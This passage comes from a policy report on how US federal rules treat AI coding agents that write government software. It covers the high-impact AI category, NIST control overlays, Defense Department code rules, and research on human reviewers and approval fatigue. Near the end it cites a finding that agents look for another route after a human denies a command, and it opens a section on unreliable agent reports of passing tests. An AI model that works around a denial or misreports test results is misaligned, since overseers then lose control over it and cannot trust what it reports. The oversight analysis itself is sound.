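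M-25-21 was still in force in late August 2026. That month the director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) issued advice to agencies, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), which says that M-25-21 controls if the two documents conflict. The government's switch to the term "Super Intelligence" does not seem to affect the memorandum's substance. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports, for example, that the department's instructions on the new wording do not change legal language.

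### What makes a use of AI high-impact

AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include people's civil rights and privacy, their access to jobs, housing, credit and critical government services, their health and safety, critical infrastructure, and sensitive government assets. The word "a" means that the AI output need not be the only principal basis.

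The high-impact AI category is separate from the FIPS 199 impact levels. The benefits agency's payment system has a Moderate security rating, but an AI model inside it could still be high-impact.

Vought lists 15 categories of use that OMB presumes to be high-impact. One category covers deciding requests for critical benefits, determining whether people remain eligible, and detecting fraud. An agency can rebut the presumption if an appropriate official documents why a particular use does not meet the definition of high-impact and notifies the agency's chief AI officer, who may overrule that conclusion.

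A use can stay in the category even when a person makes the final decision. Kupor gives the most detailed official reading of this point, though it covers only hiring. OPM wrote it in consultation with OMB, but it is not an OMB ruling. Kupor's test is what actually justifies the decision. The AI output is generally not a principal basis if an official examines the underlying evidence, evaluates the reasoning and reaches an independent conclusion, but it is one if officials simply approve what the AI produces.

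Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, worries about how agencies apply this test. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* reports that he said agencies have often concluded that a tool is not high-impact because it does not make the decision directly, even when it could strongly affect the outcome. The concern is reasonable because an official who reads an AI summary first may find it hard to judge the file independently afterward.

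### The minimum practices

High-impact AI must meet seven minimum practices.

| Practice | What the agency must do | What it requires of people |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Test for the results it expects in real use, and plan how to reduce risks | Not specified |
| Impact assessment | Document the purpose, data, costs and possible effects on privacy and civil rights | A reviewer from the agency who was not involved in development comments; the person accepting the risk signs |
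| Monitoring | Look for harmful effects and unexpected changes | Periodic human review, where feasible |
| Operator training | Train and assess the people who operate the AI | Operators learn to interpret its output and act on it |
| Human oversight | Provide oversight, intervention and accountability suited to the use, with a fail-safe when practicable | The agency decides |
| Appeals | Let affected people challenge negative effects, when appropriate | A timely human review |
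| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate, and use what they submit | Not specified |

The human oversight practice is two sentences long and does not define "suitable" oversight. In a footnote, Vought gives the example of a safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm, where waiting for a person's approval would be impracticable. The agency must still decide who oversees such a mechanism and who is accountable for it. OMB therefore requires human oversight of high-impact AI, but not human approval of every action. The nonbinding guidance from CISA, NSA and their partners is stricter about human approval.

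The signature on the impact assessment resembles an authorizing official's, but it does not replace an ATO. Only a senior official can grant an ATO, while under M-25-21, agencies are to let trained officials accept AI risk at the lowest appropriate level. OMB encourages agencies to choose someone accountable for the program's results.

The AI signature also covers more than security and privacy, because OMB defines AI risk to include the fairness, accuracy and lawfulness of the resulting decision. At the benefits agency, the program manager could be the right person to accept the risk that a model misapplies the benefits statute, but nobody has to sign for that risk unless the use is high-impact.

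### Waivers, pilots and deadlines

Only an agency's chief AI officer, in coordination with other officials, can waive a minimum practice, and may not delegate this power. The officer must explain in writing, based on a risk assessment of the particular use, why following the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify the waiver every year.

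OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to tell OMB within 30 days of granting or revoking a waiver and to publish a summary of each waiver. If an agency leaves the AI use out of its public inventory, it must still publish how many practices it waived.

A determination that a use is not high-impact is easier to get than a waiver, since any appropriate official can make it, and it exempts the use from all seven practices at once. An agency that wants to avoid the requirements therefore has more reason to argue that its use is not high-impact than to ask for a waiver.

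Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable and, when possible, let people who interact with the AI opt out. A 60-day trial of a coding agent might qualify, but letting payment recipients opt out would be difficult because the agency could not easily run two payment programs side by side.

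Vought issued the memorandum on April 3, 2025. Agencies had 270 days to update their internal policies, including those on system authorization, and to develop a policy on generative AI. They had until April 3, 2026, to document the minimum practices. An agency must now safely stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply, unless a waiver or the pilot exemption applies.

### Three uses at the benefits agency

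Using a coding assistant to write a web page that lists an agency's office hours is not high-impact, because the agency does not base any decision about anyone on the code. An online application form is a closer case, because a faulty form could keep people from applying, but the AI is still unlikely to be a principal basis for any decision about them.

Suppose the agency deploys a model that reads claims and decides who gets paid. The model's output is a principal basis for decisions about benefits, so the agency must follow all the minimum practices. The agency might be able to rebut the presumption if caseworkers made the decisions after reading each full file, but not if they accepted the model's answer after a glance.

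The coding agent that writes the payment program is harder to classify. The one-cent rounding fix is probably too small to be high-impact, even though each payment is legally binding. But suppose the agent is writing the code that calculates household income, and the statute is unclear about whether a teenager's summer wages count. The agent includes them, and 900 households go over the income limit and lose their benefits.

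An AI model chose the rule that excluded those households, but no AI is running when the program rejects them. The program adds up their income and compares the total with a limit, just as it would if a person had written the code.

### Is AI-written benefits code high-impact?

The argument against coverage starts with the scope of Vought's memorandum, which applies to functions that implement or rely on AI rather than to the whole system that contains them. OMB's definition of AI also excludes systems whose behavior comes only from human-defined rules. A payment formula looks like the kind of conventional software that OMB meant to exclude.

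Some of the practices would also fit badly. Caseworkers do not interpret the agent's output, so training them to do so makes no sense. An appeals officer who checked a payment by rerunning the program would get the same wrong answer. Change controls already govern the code. If AI writes most federal software, a broad reading of the rules could require impact assessments for thousands of routine edits.

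OMB seems to regard AI code generation as routine. Its inventory instructions list code generation, along with scheduling meetings and sorting email, among the common uses that agencies may report collectively. But agencies must report any high-impact use individually, so the list does not exempt code generation from the high-impact category.

The argument for treating the code as high-impact is based on the coding agent rather than the finished program. The agent is AI, so M-25-21 applies to the agency's use of it. The code is the agent's output, and putting it into service is an agency action that ends 900 households' benefits. OMB also recognizes that AI can create risk when nobody readily notices that a decision was made, which fits this case.

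The agency may not be able to rely on the exclusion for human-defined rules either, since no human defined the rule about a teenager's wages. That weakens the claim that OMB deliberately left this situation out, though it doesn't turn a fixed formula into AI.

Kupor describes a closely analogous case, in which agencies use AI to draft a crediting plan, the scoring guide they later apply to job applicants. Although the draft itself rejects nobody, OPM considers it high-impact unless the agency independently validates the plan and documents this before using it, because the plan will govern how the agency evaluates applicants. An income rule in a program governs benefit decisions in much the same way.

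One of OMB's presumed high-impact categories covers AI used in the "design, construction, or testing" of systems that would pose a significant safety risk if they failed. An agent that tests train-control software could fall into this category without ever operating a train, so OMB accepts that AI can be high-impact during development. However, OMB limited this category to safety risks, and a lawyer could argue that it would have mentioned benefits software if it had wanted to include it.

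The case for treating the income rule as high-impact is stronger if the agent chose the rule and nobody who knows the statute checked it. If a benefits official set the rule in writing and someone verified that the program follows it, OPM's reasoning suggests that the agent's output is not a principal basis. The same line of code could therefore be high-impact at one agency and not at another.

OMB has not ruled on the question, and agencies already differ in how they use the high-impact category. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies disclosed about 3,600 uses of AI and varied substantially in the high-impact uses they disclosed.

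The benefits agency can avoid much of the argument by having an official resolve unclear eligibility rules in writing before the agent starts, as with the rounding rule. This is less work than a full impact assessment.

### Rules for buying coding tools

A companion memorandum, M-25-22, governs how agencies buy AI. According to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, it applies to solicitations since October 2025 and has agencies decide at the start whether a purchase involves high-impact AI.

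That question is hard to answer for a coding tool because an agency buying 500 licenses may not know whether developers will use them on web pages or on eligibility rules. The agency would probably answer no, but that could become wrong as soon as a developer uses the tool on payment code. The agency should therefore ask again whenever a team starts using the tool on a new system.

M-25-22 also exempts some common commercial products that contain AI but are not primarily AI tools, according to a directive from GSA (2026), *Accelerating Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence at GSA*. This exemption might cover a text editor with a small suggestion feature, but almost certainly not a coding agent.

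Vought advises agencies to use contract terms that bar vendors from training commercial products on government data without express permission, which matters when prompts contain source code. A December 2025 OMB memorandum adds requirements for purchases of large language models. *White House AI Action Plan* (Edwards, 2026) describes these as terms on truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. They may apply to a coding tool built on such a model, but they have little to do with whether anyone reviews the code it generates.

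### NIST's control overlays

NIST is working on the security side of the problem through its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems project. According to NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, each overlay would contain controls and guidance tailored from a baseline. Agencies with similar AI systems could then start from the same adjustments.

NIST proposes five use cases:

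- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant based on a language model
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single AI agent
- using several agents together
- security controls for organizations that develop AI

The last overlay's name is misleading here, because it is for people who build AI systems, not for programmers who use AI to build ordinary software. The benefits agency, which uses a coding agent to maintain a payment program, would mainly need the overlay on single agents.

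In January 2026, NIST (2026) released an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay for discussion at a workshop. It covers one workflow that predicts when equipment will need maintenance and another that screens job applicants' resumes. The outline assumes that the organization already has the Moderate baseline in place, and it works through 11 sample controls, six of which are not in that baseline.

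The outline applies least privilege (AC-6) to AI agents and other non-human identities as well as people, and it suggests giving each automated process a unique identity. It says impact analysis (CM-4) should also cover a model's behavior, which a minor configuration change can significantly alter. It also proposes that agencies scan for vulnerabilities (RA-5) at deployment, at set intervals, and after significant changes to a model or its pipeline.

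None of the 11 samples changes what a control formally requires. NIST would add to each control's explanatory discussion and, for RA-5, fill in a blank that agencies normally complete themselves. The samples also add no human approval step. In SI-4(2), the system monitoring sample, software sends alerts to "appropriate personnel", but nobody has to approve the AI's actions beforehand.

NIST listed almost 50 more controls that the final version might include, among them those on approving changes and logging events. Even with these additions, the overlay would not automatically become a new mandatory baseline, because under the outline, organizations would tailor its controls and apply them as needed.

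The project appears to be behind schedule. NIST intended to publish drafts of an overview volume and the predictive AI overlay for public comment by the end of June 2026, but the project's page still listed neither on October 20. The overlay for AI developers is planned as the fourth of five volumes, and the one on agents as the last. NIST hoped to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources, which now looks optimistic.

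### Agency policies on AI-generated code

GSA updated its AI policy on March 11, 2026. The directive covers GSA employees and contractors, the agency's IT systems and most of the AI it acquires. GSA says the directive sets standards for assessing, buying, using and monitoring AI, in line with OMB's memoranda. It has no separate rule for AI-written code.

The version it replaced, from GSA (2025), detailed who had to approve each use of AI. A technical safety team reviewed proposed uses, and the chief AI officer also had to approve those intended for live operation. A governance board made the final decision on high-impact uses. System owners had to register their uses and any significant modifications. According to a page GSA (2026) updated in October, the agency still has a similar structure under new names, with a Chief SI Officer, an SI Governance Board and an SI Oversight Committee that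 handles new use cases.

A process like this suits deciding whether to adopt a coding agent. It would not catch the agent's choice about a teenager's wages, because the agency would register the agent once, not each change it makes. GSA also places first-draft code from its internal chatbot in the lowest of its three tiers of AI use, alongside meeting summaries and policy searches. That makes sense for a draft, but where the code ends up matters more.

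The Defense Department has guidance specifically on AI code generation. It covers secure use, appropriate limits, validation and traceability, so that teams can audit the AI-generated code in their software. The guidance supports its caution by noting that some leading AI companies restrict their own engineers from using such tools for production code. That argument is much weaker now that AI writes most of Anthropic's code.

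The clearest rule about human review is in an older interim letter from GSA. It required that AI-generated code be "manually reviewed by the approved user" for accuracy, suitability and intellectual property problems. It also barred staff from putting code from GSA's private repositories into publicly available models. Neither the November 2025 directive nor its replacement repeats the review requirement.

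The letter called for manual code review, which NIST's baselines do not include, but only by the person using the tool, not by a second developer. It was also written on the assumption that a person would be present when the model produced its answer. A coding agent that runs unattended has no approved user to read its code unless the agency names one.

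## How agencies have deployed AI coding tools

Federal agencies have described only a few of their AI coding deployments in any detail. Officials usually report how many people use a tool or how much time they think it saved, but they seldom report how often its code was wrong. The table shows what three civilian agencies have made public.

| Agency and tool | What the tool does | Environment | Who reviews the output | Reported result |
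|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury, Claude Code (dropped in early 2026) | Coding for software developers | Not stated | Not stated | None |
| OPM, Codex | Not stated | Sandbox | Not stated | None |
| Customs and Border Protection, cargo systems; tool not named | Examines old code and helps staff modernize it | Not stated | Technical staff | About 40% faster than projected |
| Customs and Border Protection, IT office; assistant not named | Helps developers write, test and deploy code | Not stated | Not stated | An estimated 11,000 hours saved in 30 days |

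### Treasury and OPM

About 100 Treasury engineers were coding with Anthropic's products when President Trump ordered agencies to stop using them, according to a department spokesman quoted in FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*. The engineers moved to OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini and began testing xAI's Grok. The spokesman said the migration "has proceeded easily".

Claude Code is a coding agent, so the risk depended on which systems it could access and how closely the engineers supervised it. The spokesman did not specify either in his reported remarks.

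OPM reported a more cautious use. In early March 2026, it updated its public inventory of AI uses to list Codex as in a sandbox phase, according to FedScoop's *OPM drops Claude, adds Grok and Codex to AI use disclosure*. A sandbox is generally a controlled environment. If OPM's sandbox has no connection to live systems, the agency can test Codex there before deciding whether to rely on it, without bad code harming anyone.

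The entry gives the first quarter of 2026 as the date of "first production use", although the tool was in a sandbox. OPM also rated Codex "Low-impact", a category that OMB's AI memorandum does not define, so it is unclear whether OPM had formally determined that the use was not high-impact. OPM told FedScoop that it planned to change the format and the risk labels.

### Old code at Customs and Border Protection

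Customs and Border Protection (CBP), part of the Department of Homeland Security, has reported the clearest results. Its cargo systems handle incoming and outgoing shipments and the duties, fees and taxes on them. According to the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to agencies' technology, CBP was spending about $25 million a year to maintain an old system written in COBOL, a programming language from 1959. CBP began modernizing parts of the system in 2018, before current coding tools existed.

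CBP uses AI to examine old databases, the procedures stored in them and the code that processes incoming messages. Thomas Mills, who runs the cargo systems directorate, said this had helped the agency modernize old components about 40% faster than projected (ExecutiveGov, 2026). He also said that technical staff must review and verify the output before relying on it.

The 40% figure is Mills's own, and it compares the work with a forecast, not with similar work done without AI. CBP initially expected some components to take five to seven years. For a five-year job, "40% faster" could mean 40% less time, or three years, or 1.4 times the speed, which would take about three years and seven months. The forecast may also have been too pessimistic, and CBP was making other changes, such as breaking many projects into two-week cycles. AI probably helped, since it is good at explaining unfamiliar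 code, but the figure does not isolate its effect.

Another CBP official, Adina Pantella, gave the estimate of 11,000 hours. GovCIO's *Cloud Modernization Fuels AI, Screening Capabilities at CBP* reports that Pantella said an AI assistant had sped up coding and improved its quality, but gave no figure for quality. Pantella also said CBP was putting AI into "every aspect of software development". The total equals about a month's work for 69 people at 160 hours each, but it is hard to interpret without the number of developers or the method behind the estimate. The saving would be 11 hours each for 1,000 developers or 55 hours each for 200, and it may or may not account for time spent checking the code.

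Mills's review requirement matters because an AI tool can write a faulty new program, or misread the old one and build the misreading into the new one. If the tool overlooked an exemption in the COBOL, importers could pay duties they did not owe, and a reviewer who read only the new code would probably miss the error. It would be safer to run both programs on the same past shipments and have someone investigate every difference.

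One Air Force team used AI to reconstruct the "lost technical and functional baseline" of an old program, and then developed coding agents to rewrite its COBOL in Java, a newer language, according to the service's own account, the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force Business and Enterprise Systems Directorate Advances Code Modernization with AI*. When an agency has lost the description of what a program should do, reviewers have little to compare the new version with except the old program's behavior. If AI also writes the replacement description, people who know the work should check it before it is used to judge the new code.

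### The Defense Department's canceled procurement

In February 2026 the Defense Department set out to buy coding tools on a much larger scale. The Army issued a call for solutions on behalf of the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. According to MeriTalk, officials said a gap with the private sector limited developers' productivity and slowed the delivery of important software.

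The department wanted coding assistants that could complete code or answer questions in a chat inside a developer's editor, and coding agents that could carry out multi-step tasks from the command line, DefenseScoop reports. The agents were to work with human oversight, so the department would still have had to decide which of their actions needed a person's approval.

A tool could offer either kind or both. It had to be suitable for Impact Level 5, a Defense Department security level that covers controlled unclassified information, and vendors could not train models on the department's code. Army Contracting Command expected tens of thousands to 100,000 users, according to a summary of its *Call for Solution* (2026).

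The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) required AI coding tools to let administrators measure how widely developers used them. It listed the ability to identify and trace AI-written code as a desired feature. If the department had bought a tool with only the required features, it might have known that 40,000 developers used the tool every week without being able to find the code the tool had written.

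Vendors had until March 6 to respond. On April 20, Army Contracting Command canceled the call "in its entirety", so it led to no awards. The cancellation notice gives no reason.

The department has since expanded GenAI.mil, its platform for general AI assistants, adding military versions of ChatGPT and Grok on August 31, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. The platform has had more than 1.7 million users since December 2025. Staff could presumably ask these assistants about code, but the features announced in August did not include a dedicated coding agent. TNW's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* reports that the Pentagon has not disclosed error rates or any internal assessment of the platform's output quality.

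In December 2025, the Air Force's personnel office asked companies about AI-assisted and "fully autonomous coding practices" for building new applications and reworking old ones. The request, the Department of the Air Force's *AI-Powered Software Development and Modernization* (2025), was market research, so it does not show that the office has let an agent code autonomously.

### New Defense Department rules for AI-written code

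Although the procurement failed, the department now has rules for any coding tools its components use. The Department of War's *DoWI 8430.01* (2026), a software instruction that took effect on September 8, makes developers and their teams "fully accountable" for the security, functionality and integrity of AI-generated code. It encourages components to use AI but treats AI-written code as unverified input. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reads the instruction as suggesting that staff could be held responsible if something goes wrong.

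At a minimum, the instruction requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functions. This is stricter than NIST's baselines, which do not require manual code review. All other AI-written code must go through the same or similar review and testing as code that people write. A team that already has a second programmer read every change must therefore do so for AI-written changes too, but the instruction does not clearly require a team that relies mostly on automated checks to add a human reader.

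The instruction does not apply to the benefits agency, which is civilian, but the same two kinds of code change in a military payroll system show what its minimum requirement may not cover. An AI-written patch to the login page would need human approval because it affects security. A change to how the program rounds each person's pay might not, even though it could give thousands of people the wrong amount. A component can set a stricter rule, and probably should for pay calculations.

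The Department of War also requires software teams to record the AI models and versions they use to generate or test software, along with any significant datasets. If investigators later found that one model version tended to skip a security check, the department could look for the projects that had used it. The instruction does not require teams to mark which lines the model generated, so someone would still have to search the code.

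Teams may put non-public code only into approved AI tools that run on the department's own systems. These tools must let designated staff audit and monitor their use. A component can request an exception to the instruction.

### The order to stop using Anthropic's products

The order that moved Treasury's engineers off Claude Code came from a dispute over military uses of AI. Anthropic had refused to remove restrictions against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In late February 2026, Trump accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the Defense Department and told federal agencies to stop using its products within six months.

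Several agencies acted within days. According to FedScoop, OPM stopped using Claude shortly after the announcement. The Department of Health and Human Services disabled its main access to Claude, then told its divisions' technology chiefs to identify what depended on Anthropic's models and what could replace them. It also told them to hold off on further changes until the department had detailed guidance.

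The order did not result from a failed security assessment, and hosting Claude in certified government clouds did not protect agencies from it. An agency whose system has an ATO and meets all NIST and FedRAMP requirements can still lose a tool the system depends on, such as a coding agent, because of a policy decision made elsewhere.

A sudden switch also makes some of an agency's evidence outdated. If the benefits agency changed to another company's coding agent, its developers could start using it the same afternoon, but the agency would have to repeat its trial for out-of-scope changes, update the documents that describe its development tools, and check the new agent's permissions. Treasury's easy migration shows that engineers can change tools quickly, but not how much of this checking Treasury did.

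Finding every use of a banned product can also be difficult. Treasury's AI inventory did not mention Claude. The Department of Veterans Affairs listed a cybersecurity tool from another company, Andesite AI, that relied on Claude through Amazon's cloud. Coding products that offer models from several companies pose the same problem, since an agency might have to block one model while keeping the product.

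Agencies can test a second tool before they need it. The State Department had built its internal chatbot on several companies' models, and a source familiar with the system told FedScoop that the order validated this approach. GSA's shared service, USAi, lets agencies try models from different companies, and ExecutiveGov reports that more than 20 agencies use it. But a second tool costs money and takes staff time, so a small agency might reasonably decide that its programmers could manage without AI for a few weeks.

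The dispute later went to court. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. In August a federal court in California struck down a related government action as unlawful retaliation, but on September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13. As of late October, Business Today had found no ruling on that request.

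On October 27, GSA and Anthropic announced an agreement that offers government bodies, including federal agencies, 40% off usage-based prices for Claude. The agreement does not overturn the Pentagon's designation or end the litigation.

Anthropic says that use of Claude across federal civilian agencies grew about 20-fold in a year, but the figure does not separate coding from other work. The company also cites a four-week pilot at state rather than federal agencies, in Utah, where 71% of the 34 developers (about 24 people) estimated that they had saved at least 20 hours.

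### What inventories and auditors count

Agencies' public AI inventories are a poor guide to how common coding tools are. They exclude the Defense Department, national security uses and most research and development. Because agencies may report code generation collectively, one entry could cover five developers or 5,000. FedScoop reviewed 20 agencies' disclosures for 2025 and found that roughly half mentioned Claude or Anthropic, a figure it called almost certainly an undercount.

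The inventory entries also vary widely. OPM's March update added Google Maps and the iPhone as well as Codex. The Department of Homeland Security's inventory lists 83 AI uses at CBP, ranging from administration to law enforcement. At NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, a pilot chatbot based on Claude helped staff edit documents and understand code. These tasks carry much less risk than letting an agent change a live system.

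The Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that the number of AI uses of all kinds reported by 11 agencies nearly doubled, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. These totals do not show how many of the uses involved coding or whether agencies had adequate safeguards for them.

*Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (GAO, April 2026) urged agencies to learn from their AI purchases. For coding tools, the most useful lessons would come from records that many agencies already keep. CBP, for example, could count how many AI-assisted changes its reviewers rejected, how many it had to reverse after release, and how long the reviews took. It could compare those figures with the same figures for code its staff wrote without AI.

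## Whether human reviewers can do what the controls assume

Several of the rules on AI-written code rely on a person's judgment. NIST expects qualified staff to analyze a change before release, the Defense Department requires a person to approve AI-written changes to security-critical functions, and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has technical staff verify what its AI tools produce. These rules assume the person can tell a good change from a bad one in the time available. Recent experiments suggest that people often can't, and that the problem gets worse as AI tools produce more code. But agencies also use reviewers for reasons other than finding flaws.

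### What a reviewer is for

A reviewer can catch defects, deter misconduct and be answerable afterwards. Suppose Elena Ortiz's coding agent submits the rounding fix and a colleague, Marcus Reed, must approve it. Reed catches a defect if he notices that the benefits statute requires rounding each part of the payment. He deters misconduct if Ortiz decides not to add $20 a month to a relative's payments because he might look. He is answerable if, after a bad release, the agency can ask him what he checked.

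Experiments on missed defects measure how well reviewers catch bad changes, but not whether review deters people from submitting them. If Reed spotted one bad change in seven, the other six would reach recipients, which is poor protection against honest mistakes. But a one-in-seven chance of losing her job and facing prosecution might be enough to deter Ortiz from submitting a bad change deliberately. The deterrent would be weaker if she had watched Reed approve 40 changes without opening them, because it depends partly on how carefully he seems to read. It does not work on the agent because the agent has no job to lose.

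Being answerable depends even less on finding flaws. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a legal registry for AI agents because current technical protocols can establish that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. Inside an agency, a named approver fills part of that gap, even if he found nothing wrong. But if the agency gave Reed 200 changes to approve in an afternoon, it would be unfair to blame him alone for missing a flaw, and whoever set that workload should also be answerable.

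### How well people find flaws in AI-written code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct evidence, a controlled experiment in which 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the visible checks in two, and contained a silent defect in the other two, meaning that it passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement. Participants could read, run and edit the code and question the agent, and they knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

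Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. A reviewer's assurance that a change looks fine is therefore weak evidence that it has no defects.

Programming experience helped. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of their silent defects, compared with 17% for the six beginners. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference. Success rates also varied widely by defect, from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

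Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This suggests that careful checking takes time that a busy reviewer may not have. It does not prove that slower reading would have found more defects, because some of the extra time presumably went into repairing the code.

The results also suggest how an agency could help its reviewers. The success rate rose from 28% in the first round of tasks to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first solutions performed. Practice may explain part of the increase. Alertness also seemed to fade quickly, although the samples are too small to rely on. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

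It is hard to say whether reviewers at the benefits agency would do better. They would know the payment program and probably have more experience than the participants in the experiment, who were mostly intermediate programmers. But the participants checked one small function at a time, with no other changes waiting.

Telling reviewers that AI wrote the code may not help much. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study of 32 people, participants took longer to review code labelled as AI-written but did not scrutinize it more.

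Psychologists described the underlying problem long before coding agents existed. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation turns workers into supervisors while taking away the practice they need to step in when it fails. Later research on automation bias, which Dissanayake and colleagues also cite, showed that people may defer to an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence themselves. Much of that work concerned pilots and plant operators, so it makes the new results less surprising but is weak evidence of how often reviewers miss flaws in code.

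### What happens to review as volume grows

The best evidence on volume comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (also called merge requests) at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer.

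The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

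These percentages understate how much code was merged without human review. If the baselines match, then for every 100 pull requests in early 2025, 11 of which had no human review, there were 310 by April 2026, about 99 of which had none. People were still reviewing more changes than before, but the median reviewer kept commenting on about three a month. Reviewers who approved code without commenting may still have read it carefully and had nothing to add.

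The company saw no obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is the best evidence that thinner review may do little harm. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. For example, a change that underpays thousands of people by one cent could run for years before anyone reversed it.

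At the same company, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merging, after allowing for size, author and month. So AI-written code did not save reviewers time. This is only a correlation, because the company did not assign the labels at random.

AI reviewers don't clearly solve the problem of high review volume. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after projects adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer, maintainers handled about 14% more comments per pull request and 10% more pull requests. Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) thought that AI had improved their reviewing, but the results do not support the idea that using it removes the difficulty of high volume. Interviews suggested that teams may adopt AI review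 because they are already overloaded.

### A capacity calculation

Suppose the benefits agency has five reviewers who can each spend six hours a week reading code, at 300 lines an hour. Together they can read 9,000 lines a week. If the agency's coding agents change 40,000 lines a week, they produce more than four times what the reviewers can read. These figures are illustrative.

The result depends heavily on the assumed reading rate. The timings from Dissanayake and colleagues are per task, not per line, so they give a rough comparison. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median AI-written pull request changed 66 lines, so 40,000 lines would make about 606 pull requests of that size. The table compares the time needed with the 30 hours the team has.

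| Assumed pace | Hours needed per week | Multiple of the team's 30 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 300 lines an hour | 133 | 4.4 |
| 10.8 minutes per change, as when participants caught the defect | 109 | 3.6 |
| 5.8 minutes per change, as when participants missed it | 59 | 2.0 |

The comparison is crude, because participants also spent time prompting the agent and repairing code, and their tasks may have been smaller than 66 lines. But even if the team worked as fast as the people who missed the defect, it would have only half the time it needs.

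If each reviewer reads 300 lines an hour, the agency would need about 23 reviewers on the same schedule to read all the code. It could hire more reviewers, slow the agents down or leave some code unread. If it keeps requiring a person to approve every change but adds no reviewers, people will probably approve changes without reading them.

### Approving an agent's requests one at a time

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an agent that asks permission before each command can cause approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

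Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of this. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

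Anthropic's automated classifier, a model that checks each command, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. Human testers caught only six that the classifier allowed, so also asking a person about every command would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6%.

Anthropic sells the classifier as part of its product and was explaining why it would prompt users less, so it had an interest in this result. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, not on their own projects, and may have cared less about damage. A developer with access to live payment records might check more carefully. But the prompts would probably still cause fatigue in real work.

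In ordinary use of Claude Code, people approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself show that they review carelessly. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, and a plan gives them more to evaluate than a typical approval prompt. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that most approval prompts in existing products show a raw command on one line, with very little information for judging it.

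Some users stop reading approval prompts, and others switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt gave too little information about what the command would do. Because the paper analyzed only reports of incidents, it does not show how often switching off the prompts causes harm.

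Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for another way to finish the task after a denial. If Reed refuses a command because he objects to its purpose, the agent might achieve the same purpose with a different command.

Agencies that use Claude Code should check their settings, because Anthropic said in August that it planned to make auto mode the default on the Amazon and Google clouds through which agencies can run the tool. Auto mode uses the classifier instead of approval prompts. Administrators can set a different default or turn the mode off. If an authorizing official has required a developer to approve each command, the agency should take one of these steps before the default changes, or ask the official whether the requirement is still worth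 keeping.

### Why an agent's report of passing tests is weak evidence

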